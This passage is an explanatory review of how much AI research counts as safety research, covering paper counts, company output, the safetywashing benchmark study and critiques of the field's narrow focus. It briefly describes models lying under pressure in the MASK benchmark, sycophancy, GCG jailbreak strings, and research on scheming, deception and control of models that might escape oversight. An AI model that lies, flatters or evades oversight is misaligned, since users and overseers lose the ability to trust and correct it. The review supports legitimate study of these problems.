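The largest of the eight clusters had 4,406 papers, and about 96% of a sample from it dealt with hostile inputs, known as adversarial examples. This looks like a real speciality, in which people mostly build on one another's work. The reward learning clusters, by contrast, lay within research on human-robot interaction, and much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. These researchers contributed to safety but were not necessarily part of a safety community.

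*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a separate cluster on AI risks and the future, where the other most cited works were books about superintelligence and the future of machines, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Measured by citations, the paper was still closely tied to the debate it was meant to move beyond.

However, the method favours specialised research. If 3% of the papers in every AI cluster were about safety, there would be about 57,000 safety papers, but no cluster would come near the 40% threshold, and the study would find no safety research. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that they probably missed many relevant papers in other clusters. They rejected one cluster, mainly about natural language processing, in which about 16% of the papers seemed relevant to interpretability. Their study is good evidence that safety specialities existed by 2021, but it can't show that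 safety research was confined to them.

### What the leading AI companies publish

The low worldwide share could be misleading if the companies that build the most capable models devote much more of their research to safety. Their share of articles on safety is higher than average. In ETO's counts for 2019 to 2024, safety made up about 7% of AI articles from Microsoft and Meta, 8% from Amazon and 9% from IBM.

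The share is higher again in research on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues identified work on safety and reliability with keywords and then a language model. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares would be 20% and 14% based on other totals in the study.

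Their definition includes bias, privacy, security and a good deal of testing, so the 16% of papers covers more than frontier safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of less than one per company per month.

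Many groups now write safety papers, but the most cited work is concentrated in a few companies, as one would expect in a small speciality. Strauss and colleagues show that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

Lennart Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, examined how safety's share of research has changed at individual companies. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. He used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a work as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over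 time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But OpenAI's total is only about six posts a year, so a single post can change a year's share by around 17 percentage points. The confidence intervals for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did.

Finke called the measure's connection to the real quantity of interest dubious. The analysis weights every item equally, but a post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers can represent very different amounts of work. Anthropic's falling share might also mean only that its product teams had begun to publish more.

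After Finke posted the analysis on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader pointed out that it had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appear only on a separate alignment website. These posts included work on detecting lies and on hidden traits that pass from one model to another through training data. Finke agreed that a new version should include them. The omission makes the reported decline at Anthropic much less convincing.

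Another reader objected that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better language models, though they often publish work on safety. If a company with 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, all equally productive, published everything, safety would make up 20% of its papers. If it published all its safety work but only a quarter of the rest, the share would be 50% with the same staff. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its papers compared with the other two.

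Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite a report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Safety's share of a company's published research could therefore rise just because the company publishes less of its other work.

### When small is too small

People who cite these figures often say that safety research is too small. That claim also depends on how large safety research should be, which counting papers cannot establish. Finke believes that companies should devote a very high share of their research to safety, but deliberately sets this view aside to measure the current share. One LessWrong commenter thought that the companies' existing safety work does nothing to prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer if they had no safety teams.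 The two could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the teams should grow.

An economist might say that safety research is too small if moving one more researcher into it from other work would do more good than harm. Judging that requires knowing how dangerous AI is, whether more research would reduce the danger, and what the researcher would otherwise have achieved. Someone who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default could think 30% of research is too little, while someone who expects ordinary engineering to catch most faults could think 3% is enough.

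Safety might also have enough people despite its small share. The 56,000 articles in the Almanac average more than 9,000 a year, and AI research could double without making any of them less useful. If one group finds a reliable way to detect backdoors, everyone can use it. For problems like this, the number of capable researchers matters more than their share of the field.

Other safety work has to grow with the field. A hospital that adopts a new diagnostic model needs to know how that model fails on its own patients, and it can't learn this from tests of a different model. If every new use of AI needs its own tests, and safety's share of research stays at 2% or 3% while the field doubles, the proportion of unexamined systems may stay the same while their number doubles.

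Frontier safety also has far fewer people than broad safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, well above an earlier forecast of 484. The estimate relies on a list of safety organisations, so it may miss people in ordinary university departments. But even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be under 2,000 worldwide. That might be plenty for a few well-defined problems, but it seems less likely to be enough if every new generation of models needed fresh study.

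Companies would also reply, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, that safety is part of how they build their products and that much of this work never becomes a paper. This is plausible, since an engineer who fixes a dangerous fault before release has little reason to write an article about it. But outsiders can't tell from publications how much of this work there is or whether it is any good.

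## The view that much safety research is ordinary research under a new name

Most counts of safety papers depend on how authors describe their work, since whoever sorts the papers usually sees only a title and an abstract. If authors have changed their descriptions but not their research, the counts could overstate how far safety has spread through AI research.

People who suspect this point first to incentives. Safety research attracts funding and the attention of journalists and governments, and reviewers may favor a paper presented as reducing a danger over one presented only as raising accuracy. They also point out that much ordinary research makes systems fail less. A better way to train an image classifier will usually reduce its mistakes on blurred photographs, and a language model that knows more will probably repeat fewer falsehoods. An author can therefore truthfully call such work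 safety research after rewriting a few sentences of the introduction. If many authors do this, the number of safety papers grows even though nobody has changed what they study.

The evidence on incentives is incomplete. Few of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker acknowledge Open Philanthropy or the other safety funders on its list, so grants from these funders can't directly explain most of the papers. But researchers may adopt the word "safety" in the hope of a grant they never receive, or because others use it.

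Because safety is a small part of AI research, a modest change in how other researchers describe their work could make it look several times larger. If safety's share had stayed at its 2023 level of 1.5%, the Tracker would have counted about 183 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Relabelling could account for the other 816 if it affected about 7% of the papers that would otherwise have counted as something else. This calculation doesn't show that relabelling happened.

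### A change of label and a change of work

Relabelling means describing work as safety research when the researchers would have done it anyway for other reasons. Suppose a group published a method in 2019 for training classifiers on noisy images and said that it improved generalisation. In 2025 the group publishes a small variation, tests it on the same images, and says that it improves safety. So far the group has only relabelled its work. The work itself would change if the group also started to measure how often the classifier is confidently wrong, and rejected a more accurate method because it made those errors worse.

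Some cases are harder to classify. Researchers on adversarial attacks have long used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase a classifier's error. A newer method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses similar information to find a string of text that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request. A researcher who moves from PGD to GCG keeps many of her habits and some of her mathematics, but her work has changed in more than name because she now studies a different failure with different consequences.

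Relabelling differs from safetywashing, which is presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety. A researcher who starts calling her work "safety" after ten years in robustness has relabelled it but may not have misrepresented anything, while a company that trains a larger model and advertises its higher score on a truthfulness test may be safetywashing even if no researcher has relabelled a paper. Most of the measurements concern safetywashing and are only indirect evidence about relabelling.

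### The 2024 study of safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Several of the team, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, so this criticism of safety research came from inside the field.

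They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model *i* is

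capability scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Next, they took each safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated

capabilities correlation = corr(capability score, safety score), taken across the models

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

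The capability score combined 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, language and mathematics. The team tested 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. A single component accounted for 78% of the variation in capability scores among the base models and 71% among the chat models, so one number summarised these models fairly well. The results describe models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral.

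A small example with invented scores shows how the test works.

| Model | Capability score | Factual questions | Resisting jailbreaks | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| B | −0.5 | 50 | 40 | 85 |
| C | 0.5 | 48 | 75 | 60 |
| D | 2.0 | 70 | 55 | 40 |

When no two models tie, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/10. On the factual questions, only B and C are out of order, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. For jailbreaks Σ*d*² is 10 and the correlation is 0. For flattery Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is −0.8. The factual test would therefore look like a measure of capability, the jailbreak test like a measure of something else, and flattery like a problem that gets worse as models improve.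 But four models are far too few to support these conclusions, because a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur in one case out of six even if the scores were unrelated.

As a reference point for high correlations, Ren and colleagues noted that SAT and ACT mathematics scores, which are supposed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average for chat models. The table gives some of the study's results for chat models.

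| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
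| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, were similar. For TruthfulQA, the correlation was 83.1%. A developer could therefore expect to score better on many safety tests just by training a larger model.

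Benchmarks for the same problem could give very different results. ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers find difficult, correlated at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to PGD attacks correlated at −41.8%. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a standard language test, and adds typing errors, paraphrases and other changes meant to fool a model. It correlated with capability at 65.5%, but the original GLUE questions correlated at 61.7%, so the changes did little to make it a separate test. Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names.

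The choice of measure can matter, as calibration shows. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, the first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

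Ren and colleagues suggested three ways safetywashing arises. People may accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Companies may try to look responsible by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please grant-makers. All three are plausible, but the study measured models' scores and did not estimate how often any of this happens.

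### Later tests and newer benchmarks

If truthfulness tests mainly measure knowledge, a better test of honesty should separate what a model believes from what it says. Several of the same researchers described such a test the following year in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). For each of 1,500 examples, they gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They also asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They counted a lie if the model answered the neutral questions consistently but contradicted that answer under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

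This result supports the complaint about older truthfulness tests and shows that researchers can respond to it with different work. The honesty score also has a weakness, since evasive answers don't count as lies. But a larger model does not score better just because it has more factual knowledge.

In the closest independent test of the 2024 findings, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and left out eight because nearly all models did equally well or because the answer format distorted the scores. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe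 behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones too, were clear exceptions. The general pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

Desai and colleagues examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

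They also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks on which a language model graded free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even when they were supposed to measure different things. So two tests may correlate because of their format, even if neither measures capability.

For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, the link between safety scores and capability is less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the fraction of safe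 records that a model correctly recognised, correlated at only 0.16. The same answers could therefore make R-Judge look like a capability test or like something quite separate, depending on the metric.

The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with the first nine models and fell to 0.16 only when Wang and colleagues had 20. The correlation between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but it was 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

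Other work from 2026 describes how more capable models can be less safe. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, observed that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. It would be hard to present research that only makes models more capable as safety progress on tests where more capable models do worse.

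### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation with capability doesn't make a property unimportant. Even if stronger models give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, such answers still hurt people who use weaker models. Ren and colleagues would reply that larger models will fix such problems anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. But a rank correlation doesn't show how quickly this will happen. If four models, from least to most capable, score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 on a safety test, the correlation is 100%, even though the most capable model is hardly safer than the least capable.

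The commenter nostalgebraist raised a related point under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study on LessWrong. The commenter argued that if scores barely differ between models, nobody can advertise a larger model as a great advance in safety, however high the correlation. One of the team, adamk, largely agreed and said they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure.

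A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by tossing coins would be unrelated to capability, but also to safety. R-Judge's main published score, known as F1, can be high even for a program that can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models they tested. Low correlations can also be due to chance. With 26 unrelated models, correlations beyond about 39% in either direction would appear one time in twenty if the true correlation were zero, so the true values behind many of the low results in the 2024 study could be zero or moderately different from it.

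A high correlation can also arise without capability causing safety. Another LessWrong commenter, shash42, suggested that newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers had more safety research to draw on. Suppose capability and a safety score each correlate at 0.8 with a model's release date. In the simplest linear case, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, well above the 40% threshold, even if neither affects the other. The commenter added that a benchmark's designers could lower its correlation by choosing more models with special safety training. In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations don't show a causal connection and might not persist in later models. He still thought they were a useful first guide to which problems will remain as models grow.

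A correlation across models is also a poor guide to what happens when researchers improve one model. Suppose a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 50 to 60 and leaves its other abilities unchanged. That would be a real gain in whatever TruthfulQA measures, despite the benchmark's 81% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues know this, but they doubt that researchers will keep controlling for general ability. They cite work on robustness to corrupted images, where early measures included such controls but researchers later drifted towards measures that didn't.

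The correlations are even weaker evidence of anyone's motives. BBQ openly included questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Performance on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. GPQA was intended to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so Ren and colleagues tested it as a safety benchmark and found a 77.7% correlation with capability. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used it to measure capability.

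The 2024 study's "around half" is a share of benchmarks and can't be read as a share of safety research, because one benchmark may appear in hundreds of papers and another in very few. The study also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, the detection of unusual inputs and backdoors. The safest conclusion is that a paper shows very little if it claims to improve safety because a larger or better model scored higher on TruthfulQA or ETHICS. A paper on jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge is much harder to dismiss on these grounds.

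### People who welcome the overlap

Some people accept that much safety work also improves capability but don't object to this. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that because people want a chess program to win, a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with what they intend. It also gives the example of debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 as a way to make AI safer and which also made an image classifier more accurate.

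*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues for seeking out such overlaps because companies will adopt a safety technique more readily if it also improves their product. It compares this to solar power, which spread once it became cheap. In the 1970s a watt of solar capacity cost $100, and after decades of investment the price has fallen below $0.30. The post lists ten recent techniques that are often presented as safety measures but can also improve performance, including training models to criticise or correct another model's answers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* likewise encourages capabilities researchers to choose projects that advance both capabilities and alignment.

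*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* describes a more controversial plan to speed up the development of the skills AI systems would need to take over safety research, so that they gain these skills before more dangerous abilities. One critic called this a bad idea but praised two of its proponents, Greenblatt and Stastny, for being open about the trade-off. Under such a plan, some capability research would intentionally count as safety research.

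These replies weaken the charge of dishonesty more than the charge of relabelling. A technique can make models safer even if companies would have developed it anyway to sell a better product. Ren and colleagues want to identify problems that would remain if developers only pursued capability, while people who welcome the overlap care more about whether a technique reduces failures at all. Both could be right about the same paper. TW123, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many arguments over the boundary are really about whether a researcher deserves credit for doing good, which counting relabelled papers would not settle.

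### How to look for relabelling directly

One could test this view directly by taking researchers who published for several years before they first mentioned safety, and comparing their papers from before and after. The comparison should cover the methods, datasets and measures of success. The people making it should read copies with the introductions and all mentions of safety removed, so that the label does not influence their judgment.

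A test of this view would also need a control group, because researchers often change topics. Suppose 80% of researchers who adopt the word "safety" keep the same methods and datasets, compared with 82% of similar researchers who don't. That would suggest that adopting the word made almost no difference to the work. If the figures were 40% and 82%, adopting the word would usually go with a change of direction.

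Authors who kept the same methods might still have become more concerned about safety, and authors who changed them might have moved to chatbots for unrelated reasons. Drafts and grant applications would help to show their motives. If a group proposed the same experiments to a safety funder as a way to prevent accidents and to a company as a way to raise accuracy, this would be strong evidence of relabelling. If researchers suddenly began using the word "safety" more often just after a new grant programme opened, while their experiments stayed the same, this would be weaker evidence but easier to find.

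Neither *Safetywashing* nor the later benchmark studies make this comparison, because they track models, not authors. Most of the Tracker's newer safety papers have no visible ties to specialist organisations, but that would be true whether ordinary researchers had become interested in safety or had only started to use the word. Anyone could use the Tracker's public classifications to find authors whose work first counted as safety in 2024 or later, and then read what they had published before.

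## The view that only a narrow version of safety has spread

Some critics accept that safety research has grown quickly but object to what it studies. They think a few technical topics about model behaviour have entered the mainstream, while most of the ways AI harms people have not. Silva and Oduro make the most detailed case, focusing mainly on harm to Black people. Chalkidis and Søgaard worry about people losing skills or becoming dependent on chatbots.

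### Silva and Oduro's argument

Silva and Oduro start from Sylvia Wynter, a Black studies theorist who holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white and bourgeois "Man", as if he represented all of humanity, and casts Black and Indigenous people as less than human. A field that promises to protect humanity has to decide which harms count as catastrophes. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety counts only harms that would reach "Man" as catastrophes, while it treats harms to Black people as bias and leaves them to others.

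They trace this partly to the field's origins, following Gebru and Torres, two critics who link the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. They also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". They point out that most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold that would trigger action if a model worked much worse for Black users in housing or employment. They name NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks as exceptions that cover discrimination.

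They derived three predictions from this argument and said in advance what would count against each. Research on racial harm would remain absent from the conferences where safety research was growing. Safety papers would rely on tests of models and seldom use evidence from people. Researchers would describe racial harm as bias, even when safety methods had caused it.

They tested the predictions on their 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and checked samples of the language model's decisions against a second model. They counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 34 papers a year to 1,282 in 2025, a 6.4% share, and overtook ethics, which had 1,213 that year. A lead of 69 papers is small enough that a slightly different classifier could reverse it. But at the seven machine-learning and language conferences alone, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836.

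Papers focused on race did not spread to those conferences as safety papers did. They stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research each year, and 55% of the 254 papers on race appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of the papers in the study.

### Evidence from models and evidence from people

About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as the fraction of attacks that get past a chatbot's defences, compared with 69% of ethics papers. A paper can use several kinds of evidence, so this figure alone is a weak criticism. But studies of people appear in only about 1% of safety papers, evidence from deployed systems in 0.8%, and audits in 0.4%. These kinds of evidence are also uncommon in ethics research, though roughly six to twelve times as common as in safety. Silva and Oduro care about the difference because researchers have often used such evidence to document harm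 to Black communities. Of the 77 papers that name these communities, 21% use evidence from participants and 19% from deployed systems.

Only 246 safety papers, or 11%, mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure barely changed as the field grew. However, the coding rules did not count general references to "harmful content" or to catastrophic risk, so an abstract about stopping a model from helping to build a weapon that could kill millions might not count. The 11% is better read as a measure of attention to everyday social harms.

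Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The small number of safety papers that discuss people doesn't fully explain this absence. The 77 papers that name Black communities are all ethics papers, and they equal about 2.3% of the ethics papers that mention harm to people. At the same rate, one would expect about six of the 246 safety papers that mention such harm to name Black communities.

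### How much follows from the definitions

The definitions may explain much of the rest. Silva and Oduro told the language model to put papers on social bias in the ethics class unless the papers treated bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. They found that race research falls under ethics, which they acknowledge is "partly true by construction". They chose this definition because companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action.

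The same caveat applies to the gap between 11% and 78%. If ethics means research on harms to people and groups, a paper mainly about such harms will usually be classed as ethics. One of the 77 papers, *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), draws lessons for AI from community work on road safety. It names Black communities and describes the problem as one of safety, but it counts as an ethics paper. If it were classed as safety, "none" would become "one".

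Silva and Oduro therefore offer three measures that they regard as independent of the labels: how often safety papers discuss race, where race research appears, and what words its abstracts use. The first isn't really independent, since it covers only papers that the model has already labelled as safety. The evidence from vocabulary is more convincing. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm in safety terms, even though several of them study safety methods and find that hate-speech filters, alignment training and attempts to make models less offensive can harm speakers of African American English. Most people would consider a filter that removes harmless posts because of their dialect a failed safety measure, yet the researchers presented such failures as ethics problems.

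This still doesn't show who keeps the two subjects apart. Safety researchers may have ignored racial harm, or the people who study it may prefer to describe their work as ethics because ethics conferences have welcomed it.

### The mix of safety topics

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as people intend). The table gives Silva and Oduro's figures for these and some smaller topics.

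| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 2% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 5% |
| Tests of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% | 26% |
| Auditing | 13 | 0.6% | 46% |

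Interpretability lowers the overall figure for harm to people because it is the largest topic and its papers are usually about the insides of networks. About 16% of the other safety papers mention such harm, still far below the figure for ethics.

In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 only about a third were, and 60% dealt with attacks, defences, tests or ways to constrain a model's behaviour. Silva and Oduro link this shift to the spread of chatbots. The number of papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and act, changed little, from 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. But other safety research grew so much that the topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, which is why Silva and Oduro say it almost disappeared.

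Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are on four topics closely connected to catastrophe. Fourteen are on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it, and 11 are on tests for dangerous capabilities. Two are on control, which aims to prevent a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned, and one is on biological risk. The AI Safety Research Tracker's summary of its results, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, lists 101 papers on the same four topics out of 2,328, or 4.3%.

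People whose main worry is catastrophe should find these numbers as troubling as Silva and Oduro do. If most of the 422 papers on red-teaming are about getting chatbots to say forbidden things, they won't do much to reassure someone who fears that a deceptive system could escape human control. The Tracker's team, which comes from the safety side, concludes that people who want to help the field should work on the relevance and quality of its research, not only on producing more papers and researchers.

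Counting by topic probably understates the attention to catastrophe, though. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one primary topic, so a paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception could count as interpretability. Many interpretability researchers hope that their methods will eventually expose a scheming model. The topic labels don't show whether the 761 papers bring that closer.

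### Harms to users' skills and mental health

Chalkidis and Søgaard point to a different gap, in research on addiction to chatbots and on deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to AI. They found 10 papers on threats to cognitive or mental health among about 18,000 in the 2025 proceedings of the main machine-learning and language conferences. They found none on deskilling from 2022 to 2025, and only two on addiction. AI companies also gave these problems little attention in their documentation for GPT, Gemini, Claude and four other families of models.

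Chalkidis and Søgaard cite early evidence that the harms are real. In one study, doctors who had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies became worse at the task. In another, with 52 novice programmers, those with an AI assistant understood their code less well. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users found that those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But lonely people may use chatbots more, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the research can't separate cause from effect.

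Their count is rough because they searched for keywords such as "deskill", "over-reliance" and "addictive", and had too many papers to check the results by hand. The search could easily miss a paper on chatbots that flatter lonely users. But even if it missed nine out of every ten relevant papers, the true figure for 2025 would be 100, or less than 0.6% of the total.

Chalkidis and Søgaard agree with Silva and Oduro that safety is too narrow, but they disagree about what it currently covers and therefore about what is missing. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat work on discrimination as safety, whereas Silva and Oduro treat most of it as ethics.

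Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect of deskilling and addiction:

- Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and illegal content.
- Accurate and inoffensive chatbots attract customers, while a chatbot that tells people to take a break loses business.
- An abusive sentence is easy to identify, but the slow loss of a skill is not.
- Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems on which they can make quick progress.
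- Universities follow the companies' agenda because the companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

They say the list is "heavily based on our perception" and needs further research. The third and fourth reasons would also help explain the mix of topics that Silva and Oduro found, since it is much easier to count successful jailbreaks than to establish that a model is scheming. The first reason should be fairly easy to test. China has introduced rules for human-like AI services that include limits on usage time and assessments of mental risk. If the law drives research, Chinese developers should start to publish more about dependence than their American competitors.

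### Work outside the conferences

One reply is that much safety research never reaches the main conferences, and Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

This reply is strong for catastrophic risks. Companies often report tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents they release with a new model, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found that cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction had received more attention in these documents over the previous two years. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), one of the best-known studies, appears as a preprint in Silva and Oduro's own references. Researchers may also hesitate to publish details of how a model could help someone make a pathogen. The 28 papers therefore show only how little of this work has passed through the main conferences, and can't be used to estimate how much exists.

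The reply is much weaker for social harms. Strauss and colleagues included research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI in their study of generative AI, and still found that work concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but on misinformation they published 53 and the companies 8. Almost all research on bias now came from the universities. Only 22 papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of these studied addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

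Strauss and colleagues also argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm done by their own products, and that outsiders can't study that harm properly because they lack data on how people use the products. If they are right, looking beyond the conferences would reveal more research on biological weapons but not much more on loneliness.

### Leaving social harms to others

Defenders of a technical safety field can also say that it doesn't need to cover everything. A researcher who studies how neural networks represent facts has no special skill at interviewing patients or auditing a housing agency, and nobody complains that vision researchers neglect speech. Silva and Oduro's own figures partly support this reply. Over the six years there were nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, and about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning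 and language conferences. So research on social harm is well established in mainstream AI, even if it is seldom called safety research.

A division of labour works only if each group learns what the other has found. Engineers who build a hate-speech filter need to know that it wrongly flags African American English, but they may never hear of it if the finding appears at a conference they don't follow. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, which makes such findings more likely to be missed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of an AI doomsday, argues that people can care about both short-term and long-term risks. It recommends a joined-up approach to reduce the risk of "inefficient specialisation".

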